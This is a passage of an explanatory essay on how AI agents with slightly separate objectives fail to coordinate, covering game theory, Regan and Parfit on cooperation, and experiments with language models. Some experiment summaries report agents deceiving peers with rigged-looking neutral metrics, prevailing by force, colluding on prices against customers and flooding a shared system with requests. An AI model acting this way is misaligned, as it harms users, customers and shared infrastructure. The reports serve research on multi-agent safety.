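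Each change gains 1 to 3 for the agent that makes it, yet both agents fall from 9 to 2. The harm accumulates because each agent keeps the bonus only until the other undercuts it, while the loss of quality is permanent.

The agents choose only once, at the same time, but they can work through the same reasoning in advance. Choosing 7 is never the best response to any belief about the other agent. If the other might choose 6 or 7, then 6 does better on average. If the other will certainly choose 5 or less, matching the highest number it might choose does better than 7. Once both agents have ruled out 7, the same argument rules out 6, then 5, and so on until only 0 is left. Both choosing 0 is therefore the only equilibrium, and it is the worst outcome for the people who use the service. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms based only on the learner's own payoff would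 converge to it.

The bonus is an indexical goal. Both agents could run the same line of code, which adds 4 to the quality if "my" part is the lower one. Their bonuses always total 4, so their payoffs add up to twice the quality plus 4. If each agent maximised that sum, the bonuses would not affect its choice, and choosing 7 would never be worse than choosing a lower number. The decline happens entirely because the agents compete over who gets the fixed 4.

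A bonus of 4 is large on a scale of 7, but Conitzer and Oesterheld note that adding more quality levels can bring the agents arbitrarily close to perfect alignment. If the levels ran from 0 to 1,000 with the same bonus, each agent's payoff would always be within 4 points of the quality, yet the only equilibrium would still be 0. An agent that goes one step below a partner at the same level loses one step of quality and gains half the bonus, so it has a reason to undercut whenever the bonus is worth more than two steps. With a bonus of 1 on the original scale, undercutting would lose 1 and gain only ½, so both agents could stay at 7.

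In a 2023 talk with the same title, Conitzer concluded that aligning individual AI systems is not enough. The example supports this for systems whose goals are each slightly biased in their own favour. With no bonus, neither agent could gain by undercutting the other, so the example does not show that perfectly aligned systems would fail this way.

Conitzer and Oesterheld also offer a second reading of the game, in which each agent is perfectly aligned with a different group of people and the two groups' interests conflict slightly. Their example of two charitable funds works in much the same way. Each fund has $10,000. Both value a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both give to the climate, each counts 40,000 units. If both spend locally, each counts 30,000. If only one gives to the climate, that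 fund counts 20,000 and the other counts 50,000. Each fund therefore does better by its own standard if it spends locally, whatever the other does, though both would rather both give to the climate than both spend locally.

### One agent for each user

Copies of the same software can also have separate objectives because they act for different people, even with no "my" in the code. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Worse Together* with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. They used four simulated environments in which several users had to share something, such as a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone.

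The agents had separate objectives in that each worked for its own user, but users who want the group's order to succeed have much in common. A single agent also differs from the group in two ways, since it has only one set of interests to weigh and nobody to coordinate with. Separate objectives may therefore account for only part of the gap.

### Copies in a public goods game

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a public goods game to test whether models treat copies of themselves differently from other AIs. In the part of the study that used real copies, four instances of one model played 20 rounds. Each round, every instance received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the four.

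An instance that contributes a point gets 0.4 of a point back, while the other three gain 1.2 between them. Contributing a point leaves the instance 0.6 points worse off and raises the group's total by 0.6. Each instance ends the round with 16 points if all four contribute everything, and with 10 if none contributes. An instance that keeps its points while the other three contribute everything ends with 22.

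The four models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. All four instances in a game received the same prompt, which was one of three types. A "selfish" prompt told each instance to maximise its own points, which gave the copies separate objectives. A "collective" prompt told them to prioritise mutual benefit, which is close to a single objective but does not specify how to measure it. A "neutral" prompt gave only the rules and left the objective unclear. The prompts also described the other players either as "three other AIs" or as three more instances of the same model, by name. Each model played 50 games with each combination of prompt type and player description.

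With the collective prompt, Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more per round when it knew it was playing copies of itself, and Llama 4 up to 1.5 more. Qwen3 contributed more for the first five rounds and then settled at around 8 points whether or not it knew. GPT-4o showed no statistically significant difference with any prompt.

The selfish prompt gives the most informative comparison, because models that regarded their copies' points as their own should have contributed more when they knew the others were copies. Qwen3 did contribute up to 2.5 points more, but Sonnet 4 showed no significant change, and Llama 4 stopped contributing earlier and gave significantly less. Knowing about the copies therefore does not seem to have consistently merged the models' goals. Qwen3 may also have contributed more for another reason, such as expecting its copies to match its choice.

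The two descriptions of the other players differed in more than the name. The prompt that mentioned "other AIs" used the words "against" and "opponents", while the prompt that named the model used "with". Some of the extra cooperation may be due to this difference in wording.

Long and Teplica also ran two-player versions, with 100 games per pair of prompts, in which they falsely told models that they were facing themselves. GPT-4o actually played Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 played Qwen3. In the first version, all the models except Llama 4 contributed less with the collective prompt when told they were facing themselves, and more with the selfish prompt. After the researchers reworded the prompts and stopped repeating the opponent's name each round, the differences shrank, and GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 mostly contributed less when told they were facing themselves. These games show that what a model is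 told about its opponent affects its choices, but none of the models were playing copies.

### Contradictory instructions and shared resources

In Anthropic's migration experiment, the researchers deliberately gave three instances separate objectives. Each was told to port the same program to a different language, and at most one could complete its task as written. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours, and sorted them by whether the conflict ended in a truce that all three accepted, ended by force, ended because all but one instance gave up, or did not end.

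Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, or about 118 of 120. The two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, did far worse, each leaving dozens of episodes unresolved. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours. But greater capability did not always lead directly to agreement. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one instance prevailed by force before the three made a truce.

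A truce did not give the instances a common objective. In several episodes, Mythos 5 instances agreed to hold a performance contest and let the winner keep the codebase. One instance, whose task was to port the software to Rust, planned to propose performance measures that looked neutral but would probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two abandoned their users' tasks. A broader reading of the instructions might have given all three a shared aim from the start, since presumably nobody wanted three incompatible versions of one program. An instance that read them this way would have had reason to stop and ask.

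Copies with separate objectives do not always do badly by their own standards. Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell goods at prices they set themselves, with identical costs and each agent maximising its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even without direct communication, they matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board. The agents avoided a price war that would have cut all their profits, but they did so at their customers' expense.

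The agents did worse in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where they all defected at the same time. The game gives each player a separate payoff, so the agents had separate objectives unless their prompts told them to maximise the total. Anthropic does not say what the prompts were. The similarity between the agents made the result worse. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, a player who defects alone gets 5, but if identical reasoning leads every copy to defect in the same round, they all get 1.

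The job-queue experiment is the hardest to classify. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other means of coordinating. To get their jobs through, the agents set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. The phrase "their jobs" suggests that each agent cared about its own, but Anthropic doesn't specify whether the instructions set separate goals or a common one. If the agents agreed to limit their requests, none would gain by breaking a well-chosen limit if they shared a goal, but with separate goals each could get more of its own jobs through by asking slightly more often than the rest.

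## Settling on the worse of two stable outcomes

Agents who share a goal can still settle on the worse of two Nash equilibria. The simplest example is a Hi-Lo game, in which two players succeed by making the same choice, one shared choice is better than the other, and failing to match is worst.

In a paper for Campbell and Torpman's *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* (2024), the philosophers Krister Bykvist and Karsten Klint Jensen imagine two rescuers after an earthquake. Several people are trapped under one collapsed building and one person is trapped under another. The rescuers' radios have failed, there is time to clear only one building, and neither rescuer can move the rubble alone. If they go to different buildings, all the victims die. The best outcome is for both to go to the larger group, but a rescuer who knows that the other has gone to the lone victim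 should go there too.

### Whiff and Poof

Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) uses a game of this kind to test moral theories. Two agents, Whiff and Poof, can each push a button or not, and neither can influence the other's choice. The numbers give the value of the resulting state of the world.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

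According to act utilitarianism, an act is right if its consequences are at least as good as those of any other act open to the agent. In this case, the outcome is worth 10 if both agents push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. Each agent acts rightly if both push, and also if neither does, because either agent would lower the value to 0 by choosing differently. Both agents can therefore do what act utilitarianism requires and still end up with 6 instead of 10.

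Regan agrees that it is obvious both should push, but he denies that act utilitarianism makes it obvious. If Poof doesn't push, for whatever reason, act utilitarianism requires Whiff not to push either.

Another reply is that Whiff and Poof are in symmetrical positions, so the theory must require the same act of both, and the best act for both is to push. Regan answers with a second game, in which the value is 3 if both push, 4 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The symmetry argument would again have both push, for a value of 3. But either could then have raised the value to 4 by not pushing, so neither would have acted rightly by act utilitarian standards. The symmetry argument must therefore rest on something other than act utilitarianism.

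Parfit later described such cases as a landscape in which better outcomes are higher ground. In *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), an unpublished draft that replies to Regan, he says that two agents who both fail to push are on a "lower peak". Each agent alone can move them only along a row or column of the table, like a rook in chess, and every such move leads downhill. They can reach the summit only by moving diagonally, which requires both agents to change what they do.

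He contrasts this with a "flat valley", where one agent's change makes no difference unless the other changes too. Voting for a proposal that needs many more supporters is like this if voting has no downside. Trying for the best outcome can then do no harm, so each agent should try. But if each wasted vote has even a small downside, the valley becomes a lower peak.

### How confident each agent must be

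Neither agent in Regan's game knows what the other will do. If Whiff thinks that Poof will push with probability p, then:

- pushing yields 10p on average;
- not pushing yields 6(1 − p) on average.

Pushing is better when 10p is greater than 6 − 6p, which means p is above 0.375. At p = 0.375, both acts yield 3.75. If both agents push with that probability, they are at a third equilibrium, which is worse than the other two.

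An agent with no idea what the other will do should push, because at even odds pushing yields 5 and not pushing yields 3. Making a mismatch worse does not change this, since the agent risks a mismatch either way. If a mismatch were worth −1,000 instead of 0, the threshold for pushing would rise only to about a 0.499 probability that the other agent pushes.

Parfit concludes that the case is a puzzle for theorists but not a practical problem. Even odds would be enough to justify pushing, and each agent has reason to expect better than even odds because the best outcome stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such outcomes salient. People who cannot communicate often coordinate on a salient outcome because each expects the other to notice it too.

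But the salient outcome is not always the best one. In another of Parfit's examples, two rescuers can save nine lives if both do A, ten if both do B and ten if both do C, but none if they do different things. Nothing distinguishes B from C, so if the rescuers aim for ten and each picks B or C at random, they will save five people on average. They should both do A, which stands out because it is the only choice that saves nine if both make it.

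Misleading evidence can also trap agents at the worse equilibrium. Parfit imagines that a credible joker tells each agent that the other will choose the worse option. Each then has good reason to choose it too. Parfit blames the joker rather than the theory, which seems fair, but the agents still lose 4 units. A false sentence in a prompt shared by two AI instances could have the same effect.

### Why a rule about acts is not enough

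Regan wanted a theory that works however many people follow it. He calls a theory "adaptable" if the agents who satisfy it are certain to produce the best results they can as a group, given what everyone else does. With two agents, act utilitarianism meets this standard when only one of them satisfies it, but not when both do.

The opposite approach is to tell each agent to do their part in whatever pattern would be best if everyone joined in. If both agents obey, the value is 10. But if Poof isn't going to push, the other agent, following the rule, still pushes, and the value is 0 instead of the 6 they would get if neither pushed.

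Regan proves that no "exclusively act-oriented" theory can be adaptable. These are, roughly, theories of the form "an agent should do the act that …", so an agent satisfies them by doing a permitted act, for any reason or none. Whiff and Poof's game is enough to show why. Suppose such a theory is adaptable and always permits each agent at least one act.

1. If Poof does not push, Whiff cannot satisfy the theory by pushing, because the value would be 0 and Whiff could have made it 6. The theory must therefore permit Whiff not to push.
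2. By the same reasoning, if Whiff does not push, the theory must permit Poof not to push.
3. If neither pushes, both have therefore satisfied the theory. But together they could have produced 10, so the theory is not adaptable after all.

The theorem rules out any act-oriented theory that guarantees the best result no matter how many agents follow it, but it is consistent with act-oriented theories that do well when everyone follows them.

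A commenter on *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, a blog post about Regan's book, objected to this standard because it judges a theory by agents who merely happen to do what it recommends. Agents who work out what the theory recommends and then do it may fare differently, because others can predict their choices. The post's author agreed that this difference matters and took it to be Regan's own point.

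### Co-operative utilitarianism

Regan's alternative makes a way of deciding part of what morality requires. Each agent should:

1. be willing to join with other willing agents in producing the best consequences possible;
2. find out which of the others are available to cooperate;
3. find out what the rest are doing, or how they would respond to what the cooperators do;
4. work out the best plan for the cooperators, given the behaviour of the rest;
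5. do their own part in that plan.

If Whiff and Poof both follow these steps, each finds that the other is willing to cooperate, and both push. If Poof has decided not to push whatever Whiff does, Whiff discovers this and does not push either. The value is then 6, the best Whiff could achieve as the only cooperator.

The proof does not apply to co-operative utilitarianism because an agent must do more than perform the right act to satisfy it. Suppose that both agents do not push because neither has thought about the other. Each has then done what act utilitarianism requires without satisfying co-operative utilitarianism.

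Larger groups show why the fourth step matters. Regan describes 100 agents who can secure a benefit worth 110 if at least sixty take part, while anyone who stays out produces 1 unit alone. If thirty refuse to take part, the best plan for the other seventy is for exactly sixty to take part and ten to stay out, which gives the seventy a total of 120. If fifty refuse, the other fifty should all stay out because they cannot reach the threshold. A rule that everyone should take part would waste the work of ten agents in the first case and fifty in the second.

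The second step looks circular because Whiff has to work out whether Poof is cooperating, which depends partly on whether Poof has recognised Whiff as a cooperator. The economist Roy Harrod had proposed a similar idea decades earlier, and the philosopher Jonathan Harrison had dismissed it as circular or self-contradictory. Regan spends two chapters and an appendix answering this charge. Parfit still calls the theory a partial failure because, he argues, it cannot fully explain how the agents manage to cooperate.

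Parfit thinks act utilitarians can repair their theory more simply, by applying their standard to sets of acts as well as to single acts. If neither agent pushes, each has acted rightly, but the two together have acted wrongly, because they could have done better. He remarks that this proposal replaces the second half of Regan's book with a single sentence. It does not help either agent decide what to do, and Parfit does not claim that it does. He thinks agents should choose by expected results, as in the calculation above.

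### Other people as partners or as weather

In *Consequentialism and Coordination Problems*, Portmore (2013) asks whether an agent should treat others as partners or as forces of nature. He gives Regan's payoffs to two agents, Coop and Uncoop. Members of their species grow a "C" on their foreheads whenever they want everyone to cooperate. Coop has the letter and will push only if Uncoop has it too. Uncoop doesn't want to cooperate and will not push.

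Portmore thinks Coop should not push if nothing will change Uncoop's mind. He compares Coop to someone choosing an evacuation route before a hurricane. One route would be better if the storm went north, but that is irrelevant if the storm is going south and the person cannot divert it.

Act utilitarianism permits Uncoop not to push, because Coop is not going to push. But Coop holds back only because of Uncoop's attitude. If Uncoop came to want cooperation and decided to push, the letter would appear, Coop would push too, and the value would be 10. Portmore thinks the mistake is to treat Coop's choice as fixed when Uncoop could change it by having the right desires.

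He nevertheless rejects Regan's theory. It requires beliefs that some agents, such as an infant who can push a button but has no concept of a plan, cannot form. It also requires agents to use Regan's procedure even if a mad telepath will blow up the world in response. Regan had thought of the telepath himself and accepted this consequence of his theory.

Portmore proposes instead that an agent's basic duty is to have, as far as they can, the desires, beliefs and intentions that their reasons support. They must then do whatever those attitudes would lead them to do. Uncoop should want to cooperate because cooperation would have the best results, and should therefore push.

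The letter on the forehead is important to this result because it lets one agent's attitude cause the other's act, which Regan ruled out when he said that neither could influence the other. Without the letter, Uncoop could have all the right desires and still be unable to make Coop push.

### Asking what we should do

In standard game theory, each player asks "What should I do?" In a Hi-Lo game, the answer depends on what the other player will do, which depends on what that player expects, and so on without end. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, argue that the standard assumptions cannot explain why players should settle on the outcome that is best for all of them.

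Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022) note in *Testing team reasoning* that virtually all people choose the better option in the few experiments that have tested this.

Making the total payoff the players' common aim removes the prisoner's dilemma, but it does not solve a Hi-Lo game. The two players in that game already receive the same payoff as each other, so adding their payoffs together only doubles every number in the table. According to *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning*, defenders of team reasoning argue from this that no change in payoffs can explain how people reach the best outcome.

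The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach separately developed the theory of team reasoning, as Gold recounts. A team reasoner starts from the question "What should we do?" and proceeds in three steps:

1. List the combinations of acts open to the team.
2. Rank them by the team's objective.
3. Do one's own part in the best combination.

In Whiff and Poof's game, the outcome is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither pushes, and 0 if only one does. Each team reasoner pushes because both pushing is the best combination. Neither has to start by predicting the other's choice, so they avoid an endless chain of expectations about each other.

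Team reasoning still carries a risk if the other player may not reason the same way. Suppose each player independently reasons as a team member with probability w, and otherwise does not push. If team reasoners push, both players push with probability w², neither pushes with probability (1 − w)², and a mismatch is worth 0. The average value is 10w² + 6(1 − w)². If nobody pushes, the value is 6, so having team reasoners push gives a higher average only when w is above 0.75.

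This is twice the earlier threshold of 0.375 because a team compares different options from a single agent. A single agent takes the other's policy as given, so it risks a mismatch whichever act it chooses. A team can compare whole plans, including one in which nobody pushes, which avoids any mismatch. A team that doubts its own members may therefore have good reason to settle for 6.

### Does a cooperative stance change the case?

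Bykvist and Jensen hold that Regan's procedure, team reasoning and several similar proposals all add an option to the original game, which is to take a "cooperative stance". An agent who takes this stance would push if the other agent were to push.

They object that this changes the game. In Regan's game, Whiff and Poof choose independently, whereas an agent with a cooperative stance would respond to the other's choice. A solution to the new game may therefore not solve the old one. The objection is clearest for physical acts such as sending a signal, which may not be available. It is less clear for mental acts, since Whiff was arguably always free to think about the problem differently. Bykvist and Jensen reply that on Bacharach's account people cannot choose to reason as a team, so team reasoning may not be an option either.

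They also argue that the new option does not guarantee the best outcome. Suppose that Whiff takes a cooperative stance and acts first, but Poof is uncooperative and will not push, whatever Whiff does. Whiff's best act is not to push. Once Whiff has not pushed, Poof's best act is not to push either. Each did the best thing possible when acting, and the value is 6.

Another difficulty arises if taking the stance requires even a little time and effort. Suppose this is worth 1 unit per agent. If both agents push, the value is then 8 if they both take the stance and 10 if neither does. A theory that aims at the best joint result would therefore imply that nobody should take the stance that was supposed to produce it.

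The last point seems weaker than the others. Losing 1 unit each still leaves the agents with 8, which is better than the 6 they might otherwise get, and people often buy insurance they turn out not to need. The objection that this changes the subject is harder to answer when the subject is Regan's original game. It matters less to someone who can decide how the agents will reason before they face the game, as a developer can with copies of one program.

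### Budolfson's Units of Good

Parfit held that a theory which gives everyone the same aim cannot directly defeat itself. Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, argues that every interesting standard of conduct sometimes does, including morality, self-interest and consequentialism. His main example has 1,000 people in isolation booths, each of whom must choose A or B. They all know the possible results:

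- if everyone chooses A, each person receives 99 units of good;
- if everyone chooses B, each person receives 100 units;
- otherwise, each person who chose A receives 10 units and each person who chose B loses 100,000.

Budolfson claims that each person ought to choose A. Everyone can see that B would be slightly better if they all chose it, but that it carries an enormous risk for almost no reward. Each can therefore be sure that the others will choose A, which would make choosing B disastrous. They all do what they ought to do and receive 99 units each, although they would have received 100 each if they had all chosen B.

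The claim is convincing for people who care only about themselves. Such a person should choose B only if they are more than 99.9% sure that all 999 others will choose B. If the others choose independently, each must have less than about a one-in-a-million chance of choosing A.

But Parfit's claim was about people with a common aim, for whom the figures are very different. Suppose each person wants the total to be as high as possible and expects the other 999 to all make the same choice as one another. If the others all choose A, choosing B lowers the total from 99,000 to −90,010. If the others all choose B, choosing A makes each of them lose 100,000, and the total falls from 100,000 to about −99.9 million. The second loss is so much larger that B is the better choice even if there is only a 0.2% chance that the others will all choose it.

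Caution alone therefore doesn't favour A for people who count everyone's good equally. To favour A, they must also be almost certain that the others will not all choose B. Budolfson assumes this certainty on the grounds that A's safety makes A salient, but his argument depends on this assumption more than he suggests.

Another of Budolfson's cases relies more explicitly on salience. Everyone on Earth must pick a number in isolation, while a neon sign reading "One Million" hangs in front of each person. If all the numbers match, everyone's standard of living rises by one millionth of that number in dollars. If they don't, everyone becomes much poorer. Budolfson says that each person should choose one million, since it is the only number that everyone might choose. Each person then gains one dollar, but would have gained a billion dollars if everyone had chosen one quadrillion.

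He also describes a stampede in which some people will be hurt unless everyone stops at once. Anyone who stops alone will be trampled and will help nobody, so each person ought to keep running. He distinguishes this from a traffic example by the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which everyone drives at 80 kilometres an hour and would be safer at 60, but a lone driver at 60 would cause dangerous overtaking. Drivers who all want to be safe can slow down a little at a time until they all reach 60, but people in a stampede have no such intermediate steps.

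### Is the worse equilibrium self-defeat?

The Units of Good case is not self-defeat under Parfit's definition, which requires certainty that people do worse when all successfully follow a theory than when none do. If everyone chose B, each person would also be successfully following consequentialism, because switching alone to A would make the outcome far worse. Success can therefore produce 100 units each as well as 99, so it is not certain to lead to the lower figure.

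Budolfson anticipates this reply and changes the example so that everyone receives 101 units if exactly one person chooses A. If everyone chooses B, nobody is successfully following consequentialism, since any one of them could have raised everyone's units from 100 to 101 by choosing A. Everyone therefore does better when nobody succeeds than when all succeed by choosing A. But the revised example does not satisfy Parfit's definition either, because if exactly one person chooses A, everyone has successfully followed the theory and the outcome is the best possible. The example has the same structure as the three-action case that led Parfit to add the word "certain" to his definition.

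Budolfson answers that the definition does not settle the matter. Parfit offered his conditions as sufficient for self-defeat and said that they might not be necessary, so a theory that fails to meet them could still defeat itself. Parfit also rejected his first definition because it misclassified a case. Budolfson thinks this shows that Parfit was trying to capture an intuitive notion that people grasp from examples such as the prisoner's dilemma. On this notion, a theory defeats itself when it directs people towards an outcome that is certain to be worse than one they could have reached by not following it.

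On this understanding, the guidance people have before they choose is what matters. Telling someone in a booth that B would have been right if everyone else had chosen it doesn't help. Budolfson supports the point with a version in which a single player chooses for all 1,000 people. Option A gives each of them a 99% chance of 99 units and a 1% chance of 10. Option B gives each a 1% chance of 100 units and a 99% chance of losing 100,000. A consequentialist should clearly choose A, and Budolfson sees no reason for the answer to change when the uncertainty comes from other people instead of from physics.

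His broader notion might seem to count too many cases as self-defeat, since cautious choices often rule out the best result. In a case that both Regan and Parfit discuss, ten miners are all in one of two shafts, each equally likely, and a flood is coming. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in one shaft and none if they are in the other. Closing the second does the reverse. Closing the third saves nine wherever they are. Closing the third is the right choice, even though closing one of the other two would certainly save all ten.

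Budolfson denies that this is self-defeat, because nobody can say in advance which other gate would do better. In the Units of Good case, everyone can name the better option beforehand.

The two sides agree about what happens to the people in the booths but disagree about what a definition of self-defeat should test. Parfit's definition concerns whether people could all follow the theory and reach the best outcome, while Budolfson's concerns whether people who follow it, with the expectations they actually have, will reach an outcome they know to be worse. In *Doing Wrong with Others*, Baum (2025) returns to Parfit's question and argues that an improved consequentialism can guarantee the best joint result in a broad class of cases. He accepts that it cannot do so in every case, but does not think this refutes consequentialism.

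Budolfson's question is more useful for predicting what a group will do, but his answer gives two different problems the same name. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better for each player whatever they expect the other to do. In the Units of Good case, everyone would have reason to choose B if they were confident enough that the others would. A trusted announcement that everyone will choose B could move all 1,000 people to the better outcome, but an announcement that both prisoners will cooperate would give neither a reason to do so.

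## Conventions that nobody has agreed

In a Hi-Lo game, the players know which outcome to aim for. When several joint plans are equally good, they can't use the payoffs to choose one. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road with no traffic rules will pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, but will collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Each wants to do whatever the other does, but neither can work out from the payoffs what that will be.

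Schelling thought that people solve many such problems by looking beyond the payoffs. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they had agreed on neither and could not get in touch. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He called such salient answers focal points.

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis explained how such a solution can last. He defined a convention as a regularity in how people behave in a recurring coordination problem. Almost everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and wants to conform as long as they do, though a different regularity would have worked as well. People can start a convention by agreeing on it, but precedent is enough. For example, drivers who kept left yesterday have reason to expect each other to keep left today. Agents that meet only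 once and cannot talk have neither agreement nor precedent, so they must rely on whatever stands out.

### What stands out to a language model

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same things stand out to models as to people. They gave more than twenty models questions from an earlier experiment in Amsterdam and Nottingham. A typical question lists five options, and two players win a prize only if they choose the same one. The score is the probability that two randomly chosen players match, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1 and perfect agreement on a five-option question scores 5.

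When told to coordinate, models from several families did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. One Nottingham question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33, while the models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. Another listed the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People who had to guess a partner's choice mostly picked 2000, but many models picked 1979 because it is the only prime, a fact few people would notice.

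Models from the same family matched each other more often than models from different families, which is encouraging for copies. But some of the features that models rely on are fragile, such as an option's position in a list. Asked to choose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favoured Florida, while models tended to choose whichever option came first. The researchers had shuffled the options, so the first one differed between runs. More reasoning did not help. With its reasoning set high, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option. Two copies could coordinate this way only if their contexts presented the list in the same order.

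Telling the models that they and their partners came from Nottingham raised their scores to human levels or above by supplying some of the background that people already share. It did not help with the list of states, where Aharon and colleagues got the models to agree only by asking for the option most unlike the others. The models then chose Ontario, the only Canadian province, and matched each other about as often as people had. People had chosen Florida, though, so a person paired with one of these models would still have lost.

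### Partners who have never met

In a stricter version of the problem, which AI researchers call zero-shot coordination, several developers each build an agent for a cooperative game without knowing who its partner will be. The agents then play together with no earlier contact and no further training. The developers may agree on a general method for building agents, but not on how to play the particular game.

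Developers often train game-playing agents by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with itself. This lets an agent settle on an arbitrary convention that its training partner is certain to share. Cross-play tests whether the convention works with other agents by pairing the agent with a separately trained partner.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever. They earn 1 point if they pull the same one and nothing otherwise. If the levers have no labels, the players can only choose at random and earn 0.1 on average. Suppose instead that one of the ten pays 0.9 rather than 1. Choosing at random among the other nine gives a one-in-nine chance of a match, worth about 0.11. The lever that pays slightly less is the only one that stands out, so both players should pull it for 0.9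 points. Parfit's rescuers, with one way to save nine people and two ways to save ten, face the same choice.

Self-play goes wrong here because an agent that trains with itself can always match on a lever worth 1. Other-play, proposed by Hu and colleagues, removes this advantage. During training, the software shuffles the labels separately for each player, in every way that leaves the game unchanged. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of strategies with the highest joint score J(π₁, π₂), while other-play looks for the pair with the highest average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all such shuffles φ. A plan to pull lever 3 then earns 0.11, because the partner's "lever 3" could be any of the nine levers worth 1, while a plan to pull the 0.9 lever still earns 0.9. In the experiment, self-play agents earned 1 in training but failed completely with separately trained partners, while other-play agents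 earned 0.9 in both settings.

Other-play stops agents from making arbitrary choices between symmetric plans, but it gives them no reason to prefer one. With ten identical levers, its agents would still earn 0.1 on average. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) makes this objection and adds a signal based on what both agents attend to during the game. Other-play also requires someone to list the game's symmetries in advance, which is hard in a complicated game.

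In some games, agents can avoid failure without a convention. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes robots that can avoid a collision by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. Swerving is safe only if the two robots choose compatible directions. Slowing down takes longer but doesn't require them to agree on sides.

### The Cat and Dog game

The Cat and Dog game puts a price on this kind of safety. Alice sees an animal, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Bob is behind a wall and has to guess which it is. Alice has four options:

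- turn on a light on Bob's side of the wall, at no cost;
- leave the light off, at no cost;
- remove the wall, which costs 5 points and lets Bob see the animal;
- end the game at once for 1 point.

Bob then guesses or ends the game for half a point. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The players share every score, so this is a common-payoff game.

The light can carry all the information Bob needs, and either code works perfectly if both players use it. The table shows the points they earn under each combination of codes.

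| | Bob reads "on" as cat | Bob reads "on" as dog |
|---|---|---|
| Alice uses "on" for cat | 10 | −10 |
| Alice uses "on" for dog | −10 | 10 |
| Alice removes the wall | 5 | 5 |

If Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to use either code, signalling and letting him guess earns an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0. Bob would do slightly better by ending the game for half a point. Either result is far below the 5 points that Alice could have guaranteed by removing the wall.

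More generally, if Bob reads the light as Alice intends with probability p, signalling is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. This exceeds 5 only when p is above 0.75, so Alice needs to be more than 75% sure that Bob will read the light as she intends, even though they have never discussed a code.

### Copies that expect to share a code

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models on this game and eight others. Some games require a shared code, some require matching choices, and some require players to take different roles. The researchers explained cross-play in the prompts and asked for strategies that would do well in it. In one set-up, a model chose each move based on the current situation. In the other, it had one attempt to write a program that could play every role.

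In the first set-up, some games paired two instances of one model, giving them the same game description but different roles. Two instances of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 points in Cat and Dog and scored 0 or less in 53% of games. Two instances of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 4.5 and scored 0 or less in 9%. Both models had high failure rates in seven of the nine games.

Models often recognised that no convention had been agreed, then assumed one anyway. In one game between different models, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that it had no inherent reason to prefer either code, but then decided that "on" would usually mean the first animal mentioned, the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called the opposite reading the natural one, guessed dog, and never considered ending the game.

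If each model has its own idea of what is natural, copies of the same model should coordinate well. To test this, the researchers told models that their partner was an identical instance. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. But it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could do no better than chance. Two smaller open models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, had removed the wall more than 95% of the time. With the same message, they removed it only about half the time when the animal was a dog.

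The new information gave the models a reasonable argument for signalling, since copies tend to reason alike. But the argument fails if the model has no stable code for its copies to share. GPT-5.2 would have needed to send a different signal for each of the two animals when playing Alice, and to interpret the signals by the same code when playing Bob. Believing that its partner was identical made it more confident but did not make the light more informative.

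The programs show a similar pattern. Hayler and colleagues collected six programs from each of five models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The table gives average scores for three of the games. "Safe option" is the score available without any convention.

| Game | Program with itself | Two programs by one model | Programs by different models | Safe option |
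|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 | 5 |
| Ten-round version with generic labels | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 | 50 |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetric version | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8 |

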